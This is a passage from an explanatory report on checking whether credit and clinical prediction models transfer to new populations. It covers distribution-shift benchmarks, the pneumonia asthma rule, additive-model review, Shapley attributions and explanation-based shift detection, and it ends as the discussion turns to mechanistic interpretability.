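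An average over several countries can also mislead. *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia* (Mullick, Nourin and colleagues, 2026) used survey data on 796,374 women in five countries. The survey organisers asked only some of the women about domestic violence, and the models predicted which women would be selected for these questions, not which women had experienced violence. When the researchers left each country out of training in turn, the AUC fell by only 0.006 on average.

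| Country | Trained in the same country | Trained on the other four | Survey-design variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.875 |
| India | 0.920 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| Myanmar | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| Nepal | 0.633 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Pakistan | 0.610 | 0.622 | 0.627 |

The loss in India was 0.08, but small gains in the other four countries offset more than half of it, so the average loss across all five was 0.006. India supplied 91% of the women, so leaving it out removed most of the training data. Part of India's loss may come from the smaller training set rather than from any difference between India and its neighbours.

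Within the households chosen for these questions, the organisers generally select one eligible woman at random, so a woman is certain to be selected if she is the only one eligible and has a 50% chance if there are two. Mullick and colleagues built a simple model for each country from variables of this kind, mainly the number of eligible women and the size of the household. In all five countries, the simple model did slightly better than the full model trained on the other four (last column). Within India, adding the women's age, education, marital status and other characteristics raised the AUC by 0.07, but this advantage disappeared when the training data came from the other countries.

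A lender could likewise compare a large imported model with a small local scorecard that uses two or three obvious inputs. If the imported model does no better, there is little reason to use it, even if its AUC has barely fallen.

### How large the losses are, and what kind of shift causes them

TableShift, the set of 15 tasks from Gardner and colleagues cited earlier as evidence on the accuracy line, is the widest comparison for tables of data like a lender's. Each task divides a real dataset into a source and a target. A well-tuned tree model lost between 1.25 and 34.49 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task. The largest loss was in predicting whether pupils at schools outside the source data would answer their next question correctly. The model lost 22.58 points in predicting repayment of home-equity loans, where the source and target borrowers had different levels of estimated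 risk.

Gardner and colleagues included a task only if its accuracy changed significantly between source and target, so these figures do not show how often models fail in new populations. They do show how much the result depends on the populations being compared. Several tasks use Folktables, a collection that Ding, Hardt and colleagues built from US census surveys in 2021. A model that predicted whether people had a high income lost 1.25 points of accuracy between regions of the United States, and one that predicted receipt of food stamps lost 2.39. A model that predicted public health insurance lost 14.46 points between people who differed in disability status. All of these people live in one country, so national borders are not a reliable guide to where large differences occur.

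Accuracy also exaggerates some failures. A rule that predicts repayment for everyone is 92% accurate where 8% of borrowers default and 84% accurate where 16% do. Its accuracy falls by 8 points even though it never learned a relation between the inputs and default that could fail to carry over. In TableShift, the loss of accuracy correlated with the change in the outcome rate at about 0.7. Some of the loss may therefore come from the change in the outcome rate itself, rather than from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. AUC and calibration can distinguish these two causes, so they are worth reporting alongside accuracy.

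Gardner and colleagues tried 19 methods, including several designed to withstand a shift. None consistently beat ordinary tree models, and none eliminated the loss of performance in the target. The methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap between source and target by doing worse in the source, not by doing better in the target. It is therefore better to choose between two models by comparing their results in the target than by comparing how much performance each one lost between source and target.

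Researchers disagree about how much of the performance loss comes from concept shift. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between their measure of concept shift and the size of the loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues, however, found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind of natural shift in the five tabular datasets they examined. Their paper, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), introduced a set of tests called WhyShift.

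The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about which tasks had the largest losses and the other is about which kind of shift was most common. Concept shift could be present in nearly every task and still not explain why some tasks had larger losses than others. Neither collection is a random sample of the situations where organisations use models, so neither can be used to estimate how likely a particular lender is to encounter concept shift.

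### What separates the rules that transferred

The anaemia models kept most of their ranking ability in the new population, losing 0.03 to 0.06 from a starting score below 0.7, while the hiring models fell from about 0.9 to chance. Comparable inputs cannot explain the difference, because the surveys in South Asia and the hiring platform in Mexico both used standard questions. Better performance on the original population does not explain it either, because the hiring models started with the higher scores.

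Whether the same process produces the outcome in both places explains the results better. Survey organisers in all five South Asian countries follow much the same selection procedure, so the part of P(Y | X) that comes from the procedure is similar by design. Staff turnover at different employers has no such shared procedure behind it. Anaemia is an intermediate case. A child's age was the strongest predictor in every type of model, but malaria and inherited blood disorders also cause anaemia. These conditions are more common in some countries than in others, and the surveys' shared inputs did not include them.

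Variety in the source data may help as well. The anaemia models trained on 15 countries gave steadier results than those trained on one, but they also had far more data, and the study does not separate the two effects.

This explanation rests on a few studies of very different outcomes, and none of them tested a credit model in a new country. Loan repayment probably resembles anaemia more than survey selection. Some causes of default, such as too little income for the size of the debt, should matter almost anywhere. Others depend on local bankruptcy law, how hard lenders pursue late payments, and whether relatives usually help. A lender could reasonably hope that its scorecard will still rank applicants better than chance in a new country, but it has much less reason to expect that about 10% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% will default there.

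## Reading the rule of a transparent model

A *transparent model* is one whose complete rule a person can read, such as a scorecard. If a lender uses one, a reviewer can make another check before any outcomes arrive from a new country. The reviewer can ask why each part of the rule predicts the outcome at home, and judge whether the same reason holds in the new population.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists transfer to unfamiliar conditions among the reasons people want interpretable models. The usual performance measures need only predictions and outcomes, so someone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those measures leave out, such as knowing how the model will behave when conditions differ from those in the training data. Lipton's example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die.

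### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

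Another system in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

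The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, perhaps a similar one for pregnant women. So they chose logistic regression, where they could find the asthma weight and change it.

Intensive care was an unrecorded variable, and P(Y | X) would change if different patients received it. That could happen if the model were moved to another hospital, or if the same hospital used it for a new purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and the asthma rule is correct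 for that.

### How to read an additive model

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible transparent model to data on 14,199 patients from the project, 11% of whom had died. It was a *generalized additive model*, which has the form

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death. The function g converts it to a scale on which effects add up, here the logarithm of the odds, and b is a baseline. Each *shape function* fⱼ gives the points a patient receives for their value of one input. In logistic regression the shape functions are straight lines, and in a scorecard they are flat steps.

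A reviewer reads a shape function as a graph, with the input along the bottom and the points up the side. Caruana and colleagues set the average of each function to zero across the training patients, so values above zero raise the predicted risk and values below zero lower it. Their graph for age stays at −0.27 until about age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Suppose the baseline is −2.2 (a 10% risk) and a patient's other terms are all zero. The predicted risk is then 1 / (1 + e²·⁴⁷) = 8% at age 40 and 1 / (1 + e¹·⁸⁵) = 14% at age 86.

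Because the model adds the points together, a reviewer can examine one graph at a time. Terms for pairs of inputs need a two-dimensional plot instead. The pneumonia model had a term for each of its 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs, including one for age and cancer. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, so transparency did not reduce accuracy here.

Lenders can fit such models too. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) compared models using loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. They found that transparent models with ten inputs performed about as well as an opaque model with nearly nine times as many. With ten inputs, there are few enough graphs to discuss each one.

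### Reviewing a model term by term

1. For each term, write down why it predicts the outcome in the source population. If there are several plausible reasons, list them all.
2. Name the local institution or practice that each reason depends on.
3. Find out whether the target population shares it, preferably from people who work there.

The table applies these steps to five terms of the pneumonia model. The reasons come from Caruana and colleagues, who present several of them as guesses.

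| What the graph shows | Likely reason | What the reason depends on | What to ask the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk | Asthma patients go straight to intensive care | Admission practice | How many of its asthma patients go there? |
| The risk is low if blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, is 0 | Doctors skip the test for patients who seem healthy, and the database then contains a 0 | Testing and recording habits | Whom does it test, and how does it record a missing result? |
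| There are no heart rates between 40 and 120 | Staff entered normal rates as 0 | Recording habits | Does it record the actual rate? |
| The risk jumps at age 67 | Retirement may change people's insurance and activity | Pension and insurance rules | When do these change for its patients? |
| The risk rises steeply above 40.5 °C | A very high fever often means a serious infection | Mostly biology | Does it measure temperature in the same way? |

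The heart-rate term would be unreliable in any hospital that records a healthy patient's pulse as 80, because the model had no training cases near that value and its prediction there would depend on how it happened to fill the gap. The graph makes this gap obvious, but a reviewer who knew only that both hospitals had a "heart rate" column could easily miss it. Jumps at round numbers can also point to problems. According to Caruana's 2022 slides, they almost always come from human decisions or policies, which are among the things most likely to differ elsewhere.

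An invented example for asthma shows what the review can achieve. Suppose 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while 11% of other patients die. The source hospital sends 95% of its asthma patients to intensive care, so 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.7% of them die. A new hospital sends only 40%, so 14.4% die. If the two kinds of patient are otherwise alike, the right value for the asthma term is about −0.5 in the source hospital and +0.3 in the new one. The sign changes when the share sent to intensive care falls below 64%. The new hospital could find that share in its admission records before collecting any outcomes for the model.

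The reviewer would still have only a hypothesis. The calculation needs the death rates of asthma patients with and without intensive care, and the model contains neither. The source data cannot reliably supply the death rate without intensive care, because almost all the asthma patients received it. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to learn its effect.

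The stated reason could also be wrong or incomplete. In a later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton says only that intensive treatment is "presumably" the explanation, and Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If seeking care sooner accounts for most of the effect, the asthma term would still hold under a different admission policy but might fail where patients struggle to reach a doctor. The term looks the same under either explanation.

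The same questions apply to a credit scorecard. A reviewer who asks them about account age might notice that the penalty for a short credit history depends on most people with short histories being young. Lipton mentions another input, the debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. The weight on this input therefore depends partly on how many borrowers know this, which may differ between a country where credit advice is common and one where scoring is new.

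### Why a readable rule can still mislead

The lender's rule about house moves is completely transparent, yet it works in target A and fails in target B. Reading the rule prompts the lender to ask why people move in the new city, but the answer has to come from elsewhere.

The asthma rule attracted attention because doctors knew that asthma should raise the risk. A rule that matches what doctors expect would not stand out in this way, even if it depended just as heavily on local practice. Reviewers are therefore likely to be better at finding rules that look strange than rules that look sensible but don't hold in other populations.

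A weight also doesn't reveal what the input stands for, because it depends on which other inputs the model has. Lipton's example is that flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes indicators such as old age. Suppose a population has equal numbers of older and younger adults:

| | Share vaccinated | Flu risk, vaccinated | Flu risk, unvaccinated |
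|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 80% | 12% | 20% |
| Younger adults | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| Everyone | 50% | 10.2% | 8% |

A model that leaves out age gives vaccination a positive weight, because most vaccinated people are old, but the weight becomes negative when age is included. Both weights correctly describe the source population, but the positive one would be wrong in a country that vaccinates all ages equally. The weight on asthma may also depend on which other features the model includes. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining the pneumonia model would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk.

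This makes it risky to judge transfer by fitting a model in each population and comparing the weights. The weights may differ only because the inputs overlap differently, and even real differences may barely affect accuracy, as the flat maximum effect showed for scorecards. But a small change in accuracy doesn't show that a difference is harmless. A wrong asthma term affects only patients with asthma, so the AUC for a whole hospital might barely fall even if the term led the hospital to send home some of the people in greatest danger. Reviewing the model term by term is useful partly because it draws attention to such groups.

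Different sets of graphs can fit the same data almost equally well, a problem called underspecification. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a way to approximate the set of additive models that fit a dataset almost equally well. A user can then ask for one with a particular property, such as a blood-pressure curve that only falls. In the paper's examples, meeting such a request changed the curves for the other inputs only slightly. A reviewer who approves one model's curves has therefore not shown that the data support those curves over others. However, the reviewer can choose from these models the one whose curves are most likely to hold in the target population.

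A transparent model can also be too large to read easily. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. Instead of going through them all, they examined the six that contributed most to risk for each of three patients. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, experts still had 389 rules to consider after automatic filtering. Lipton argues that a sufficiently large linear model or deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

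### Whether reviewers spot the rules that fail

The most direct test comes from two children's intensive care units in California. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a child would successfully come off a ventilator 12 hours later. Their model, trained in one unit, consisted of 46 readable rules, each identifying a group of patients by features such as time on the ventilator and level of sedation.

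Researchers asked 25 clinicians whether the group of patients defined by each rule had a better or worse chance of success than patients in general. They then ranked the groups by the clinicians' answers and, separately, by the training data. They reduced the influence of rules on which the two rankings disagreed, especially where the clinicians agreed with one another.

In the unit that supplied the training data, the best version of the reviewed model had an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.817 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other unit, the review raised the AUC from 0.791 to 0.799 (95% interval for the gain: 0.002 to 0.013). One would expect this pattern if the clinicians had identified rules that held only in the training unit, since removing such rules would improve predictions only in other units.

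The most disputed rule fits that account. It described children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were somewhat less sedated than average. None of them came off it successfully in the training data, so the rule ranked lowest for chance of success, but the clinicians ranked it 43rd out of 46, among the groups with the best chances. The success rate was 20% among the first unit's test patients and 40% in the second unit.

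The gain was small, though, at roughly a quarter of the difference in AUC between the two units. That figure is for the best of the seven versions of the reviewed model that Digitale and colleagues compared, so it probably overstates the method's benefit. The conditions were also favourable. Both units belonged to one health system and used the same brand of record software. The clinicians who reviewed the model worked in one or both units, so some knew the target population at first hand. A lender's head office usually knows much less about borrowers in a country it has yet to enter.

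Two second-hand reports also suggest that expert input can help models generalize. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes an earlier study in which expert review of learned rules improved predictions on a separate sample but not on the original test set. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) cites work on students who exploit tutoring software to get answers without learning. In that work, thirteen patterns based on an expert's knowledge generalized better to other learning environments than a machine-learned model did.

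Other medical projects show that a full review is practical, but not that it improves transfer. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) limited their additive model to at most 100 terms so that people could inspect it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on grounds for exclusion, then discussed every graph and removed the problematic ones. The final model did about as well as an opaque one at the same German hospital, with an AUC of 0.680 against 0.665. The team retrained both models for a second test on data from the United States, so that test does not show whether the German rule would have worked there.

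*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets physicians redraw a shape function and record why. One physician used it on a model of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and flattened a dip in risk for children with temperatures of 103 to 104 °F. The dip might have reflected delays in treatment, and the physician feared that it would make sick children look healthier than they were. The reasoning is sensible, and a written record of it would help a reviewer at another hospital, but a curve that matches medical knowledge is not necessarily more accurate there.

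Transparency can even make mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Some people saw the model's weights and others didn't, but both groups saw the same predictions. The first experiment ended with two unusual apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these errors.

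The likely cause was too much information. When the researchers added a note that the apartments were unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. In an experiment where people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights also did better at correcting mistakes. The participants were laypeople checking single predictions, not specialists reviewing a whole rule, but a new population also tends to bring unusual combinations of inputs.

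People may also fail to understand a rule even when it is explained correctly. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only 14 of the 51 participants who received fully correct explanations of an AI system's decisions could name the feature behind those decisions. The system was not a transparent model, so the figure may not apply to a scorecard, but it is a reason to check that reviewers understand a rule before relying on their approval.

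To use these findings in its review, a lender could describe groups of applicants to people who know the new country, point out the combinations that were rare at home, and ask them to estimate each group's default rate before showing them the scorecard's prediction. The first groups to include in a small random sample of loans would then be those where the estimate and the prediction differ most.

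## Explaining an opaque model in both populations

A lender cannot review a neural network or a forest of several hundred trees term by term. The lender can instead compute a *post-hoc explanation*, which summarises how a trained model uses its inputs, for applicants at home and in the new country, and compare the two. The comparison requires no outcomes, so the lender can make it as soon as applications arrive.

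Most of these explanations are *feature attributions*, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Even an accurate attribution describes only the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that such an attribution identifies the features that influence the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

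*Shapley values* are among the most widely used attributions. Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

Suppose an analyst learns an applicant's inputs one at a time. Before learning any of them, the analyst's best guess at the model's prediction is its average over some *background population*. Each input then changes the guess, until it equals the model's actual prediction. The size of each change can depend on what the analyst already knows, so the Shapley value of input j averages the change over every possible order:

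φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the background population. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

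For example, suppose a model predicts a 25% risk of default for unemployed people who have just moved house and 5% for everyone else. In the background population, half the people have just moved and half are unemployed, independently of each other, so the average prediction is 10%. If an analyst learns these two facts about an unemployed mover one at a time, the first raises the expected prediction from 10% to 15% and the second raises it to 25%, whichever order they come in. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 percentage points. The two values add up to the 15-point difference between this applicant's prediction and the average, as Shapley values always do.

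In a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference. Learning an input replaces its average with the applicant's own value, so

φⱼ = bⱼ · (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

where bⱼ is the model's coefficient for the input.

### The comparison group changes the explanation

The mean in this formula comes from the background population, which the analyst chooses. Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.01 to the log odds of repayment for each month of average account age. One newcomer's accounts are 12 months old on average. The mean of this feature is 120 months among settled applicants and 18 months among newcomers.

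| Background population | Attribution to account age | Apparent effect on the odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Settled applicants | 0.01 × (12 − 120) = −1.08 | Cuts them by about two-thirds |
| Newcomers | 0.01 × (12 − 18) = −0.06 | Cuts them by about 6% |

The rule, the person and the prediction are the same in both rows. Both attributions are correct, because one compares the applicant with a typical settled resident and the other with a typical newcomer. In the second row, the remaining −1.02 is part of the newcomers' lower average prediction.

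A reviewer who explains each population against its own average can therefore miss the main difference between them. The attributions to account age would average zero in both populations, which would hide the penalty that nearly all newcomers share. Ranking inputs by the average size of their attributions, as analysts often do, has the same problem. If every newcomer's account age were between 6 and 30 months, no attribution would be larger than 0.12 in size, and the model would seem to barely use account age for newcomers. To compare populations, an analyst should use the source as the background for both. The average attribution among newcomers is then 0.01 × (18 − 120) = −1.02.

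When inputs are correlated, one must also choose how to fill in the unknown ones. Tejero (2022), in *Unwrapping Black-Box Models*, explains that the general-purpose methods in SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, treat inputs as independent. They may therefore run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30-year-old accounts. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) raises the same concern about language models, since SHAP averages over combinations of inputs that were probably absent from a model's training data. The alternative is to fill in the unknown inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. This avoids impossible people, but it can credit an input that the model does not use. If a model uses account age but not the applicant's age, learning that someone is 22 still lowers the expected account age, and with it the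 expected prediction.

Using data on 3.2 million mortgages, Tejero tested SHAP at the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, on a neural network that predicted mortgage default from 19 inputs. SHAP gave very little importance to loan status, although three other measures ranked it second. The results also varied from run to run. When Tejero explained the same mortgage 20 times with the same background sample, the attribution to the loan's original maturity averaged −0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Averaging over thousands of applicants would reduce this noise, but it would not correct a method that consistently overlooks an input. Tejero advises caution with credit data because they usually contain correlated inputs, many categories and missing values.

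### Comparing attributions to detect a shift

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) computes Shapley values for held-out source records and for target records, then trains a classifier to predict each record's population from them. If the classifier's AUC is close to 0.5, the method has found no difference in how the inputs contribute to predictions. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's coefficients indicate which inputs are responsible. The method resembles the two-sample classifier that compares inputs directly, except that it takes the model into account.

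One advantage of comparing attributions between populations is that it can filter out changes that do not affect the model. In a simulation, Mougan and colleagues shifted an input that had no relation to the outcome. A test on the inputs flagged the change, but the attributions stayed the same.

Tests on the attributions can also detect a change in the correlation between inputs. In another simulation, the outcome depended on the product of two inputs, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. Each input's own distribution stayed the same, so testing each one separately detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). Tests on the attributions did, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ from 50,000 records per population. A two-sample classifier on the inputs could also detect this change, so the advantage of attributions here is over testing inputs one at a time.

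Attributions can differ even when the predictions have the same distribution. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs. In the source, one input ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and in the target the ranges are swapped. The swap changes the distribution of each input's attributions but not the distribution of the totals. A lender could likewise see its usual spread of scores in a new country because higher incomes there offset shorter credit histories.

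For a linear model with a fixed background and independent inputs, the method amounts to comparing the inputs that have nonzero coefficients. Each attribution is the input minus a constant, multiplied by its coefficient, and an ordinary logistic regression separates two populations equally well before and after such a rescaling. An input with a tiny coefficient can therefore trigger the alarm as easily as account age, even though it barely changes any prediction.

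Mougan and colleagues also used census data to predict who had a commute of more than 20 minutes. They trained a model on California in 2014 and applied it to US states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The census gives people born in Puerto Rico their own citizenship code, which is rare in California, so this result may partly reflect how the census records birthplace. The change in attributions gives a reviewer something useful to investigate, but it does not show whether the model predicted commutes badly in Puerto Rico.

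### Splitting a change in the average prediction

A lender may first notice a shift when its approval rate changes. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley formula to divide a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the make-up of the population.

Suppose a decision tree predicts a 5% risk for applicants who have not moved, 10% for movers with a job and 30% for movers without one.

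| | Source | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who moved | 20% | 60% |
| Movers who have a job | 50% | 80% |
| Average predicted risk | 8% | 10.4% |

If only the share of movers changed, the average prediction would rise from 8% to 14%. If the share of movers with jobs had already changed, it would rise from 6.8% to 10.4%. The additional movers therefore contribute the average of these two increases, (6 + 3.6) / 2 = 4.8 percentage points. By the same method, the higher employment among movers contributes −2.4 points, and the two contributions add up to the total increase of 2.4 points. The lender now knows to find out why so many people move to the new city and whether the city's records define employment in the same way.

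The division is exact for a single tree. For a forest, Bewley and colleagues use the tree that leaves the least of the change unexplained, and for a neural network they fit a small tree to the network's predictions. On a diabetes dataset, a small tree fitted in the ordinary way left 73% of the change unexplained, while one fitted with a method designed for the purpose left 8.1%.

They tested the method on 250 shifts in US census data, each between two random combinations of state and year. For every type of model, the method left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average, although it occasionally left much more. It also tracked the effects on predictions more closely than explanations adapted from Kulinski and Inouye, whose original approach describes a shift in the inputs without using a model.

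Even when nearly all of a change in a model's predictions can be attributed to particular features, its cause can still be unknown. In one example, a random forest predicted a rate of malignant breast tumours 25 percentage points lower in later cases than in earlier ones. Bewley and colleagues traced most of the fall to a larger share of samples with low scores for one feature of the cell nucleus. That share could have grown because doctors had begun to examine healthier patients, or because a laboratory had begun to score samples differently, which would be a fault in the data.

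### Why neither method detects concept shift

Targets A and B have identical applicants, so each method gives the same results in A as in B, although the lender's rule works only in A. The rule predicts a risk of 20% for movers and 5% for everyone else. Relative to the source average of 8%, these predictions give attributions of +12 and −3 points. The method of Mougan and colleagues gives an AUC of 0.70, and ShapShift attributes the 6-point rise in average predicted risk to the larger share of movers.

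If the applicants also matched those in the source population, the AUC would be 0.5 and the average prediction would not change, whatever the default rate among movers. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy without further assumptions. An analyst who had outcomes from the target population could instead measure the loss of accuracy and analyze what contributed to it.

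### Whether explanations expose a misleading input

Explanations might still show, before any comparison, that a model relies on something that will not carry over. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on models that classified X-rays and pictures of dogs. They added a misleading signal, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They checked that adding the signal to other images made the model predict that class more than 85% of the time.

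When an image contained the tag, heat maps of the important pixels usually highlighted it, often even for models that ignored the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. On hand X-rays, four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not. On dog pictures, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a model used it. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur.

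Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who did not know about the misleading signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 without an explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who knew about the signals, the median was below 3 only in the group that used a method that tests whether a network responds to a concept the user has named in advance.

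An explanation may miss a misleading signal that the model learned in training because the new data do not contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model trained to rely on an artificial patch. The model then often mistook sheep for cows in images without the patch, and a standard heat map highlighted the sheep because there was no patch to highlight. Tables are better in this respect, since an absent fraud flag still appears as a zero and can receive an attribution, but a variable that was never recorded has no column to receive one.

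Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which showed that explanations can contain information that people fail to see. For each of three misleading signals, they used images of simple shapes to train 100 models that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. A classifier given only an explanation correctly identified which kind of model had produced it 71% to 89% of the time, even for models that were not used to train the classifier. Better tools might therefore be possible, but a lender could not easily use this one, because the classifier learned from models that researchers had deliberately made faulty, and a lender that does not suspect a problem has no such examples.

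Newer methods have had some success with signals that researchers plant themselves. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measures how much an image model relies on real concepts as a shortcut becomes more useful in training. Its measure fell along with the model's accuracy on images without the shortcut, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 on two datasets. Three versions of a rival method gave inconsistent results. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses a well-known case in which a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on pictures of horses. It disputes the common inference that heat maps can systematically find such shortcuts, and argues that they respond to how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is.

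Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, where a hospital tag looks out of place once someone notices it. A misleading credit input may look sensible. An attribution could correctly rank account age among the most important inputs for recent immigrants, and most lenders would see nothing wrong, since account age does predict repayment. The Federal Reserve found the error by comparing scores with repayments.

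A reviewer who already suspects an input can check it more directly. *UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, looks at training cases where a suspicious cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. If the model still predicts the label that usually goes with the cue, more often than it does when the cue is absent, it probably relies on the cue. The lender could look only at source applicants who repaid. Its rule refuses all the movers among them and none of the others, so it clearly relies on moves. This check doesn't show whether the rule should rely on moves in the new city.

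### Why a high faithfulness score is weak reassurance

Software vendors and researchers often support an explanation with a *faithfulness* score, which is meant to measure how well the explanation describes the model. A common test replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. But the altered records may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the records are strange rather than because the replaced inputs were important. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that these tests do not check for this.

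Image studies show that the scores can be badly wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately absurd explanation called Fake-CAM that scored better than leading methods. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests often could not reliably distinguish valid explanations from random ones. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites work in which the choice of replacement value changed the ranking of six attribution methods. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model to reduce the problem and reports better results than earlier tests, though only its own developers produced those results.

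The same thing can happen with credit records. If a test replaces a newcomer's average account age of 12 months with the source average of 120, but leaves the age of their oldest account at 18 months, the record becomes impossible. Newcomers' records may also be unusual before the test alters them. A faithfulness score from the source population is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are accurate in the target.

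### When to compare explanations

The comparison is most useful when the model is complex and has many inputs, the lender has applications but no outcomes from the new population, and the lender can ask people who know that population about the results. With a scorecard, the lender can compare the points directly. If the lender already has enough outcomes, it should test the model on them first.

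Comparing attributions should change the decision to approve or reject the model if it reveals a recording error, or if it shows that many of the model's decisions depend on an input that may mean something different in the target. A high AUC from the classifier that compares attributions is not a reason to reject the model, since targets A and B both give 0.70, and an AUC of 0.5 is not a reason to approve it.

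Suppose the newcomer with an attribution of −1.08 for account age has a predicted default risk of 12%, and the lender refuses loans when the risk is above 10%. The odds of repayment are 88 to 12, or 7.3 to 1. Without the penalty for account age, they would be 7.3 × e¹·⁰⁸ = 21.6 to 1, a risk of 4.4%. With half the penalty, the risk would be 7.4%. The lender would approve the loan in either case, so the refusal depends on account age meaning nearly the same for newcomers as for settled residents.

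The lender can count how many refusals depend on account age by changing the account ages and running the model again, as long as the altered records stay realistic. If only a few do, staff could review them by hand. If most refusals of newcomers depend on account age, the lender should stop using the model to refuse newcomers automatically until it has repayment data from newcomers with short files.

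## Predicting failure from the inside of a neural network

Feature attributions, such as Shapley values, relate a network's inputs to its output without examining the calculations in between. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies those calculations. If it could identify the rule a network has learned, a reviewer might be able to predict how the network will behave on a new population by studying how it works on the population it was trained on.

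In the earlier example, house moves and phone-number changes always went together in the source population, so a network could rely on either and get the same score. The claim to test is that a network's internal workings on source data show which rule it will follow in another population.

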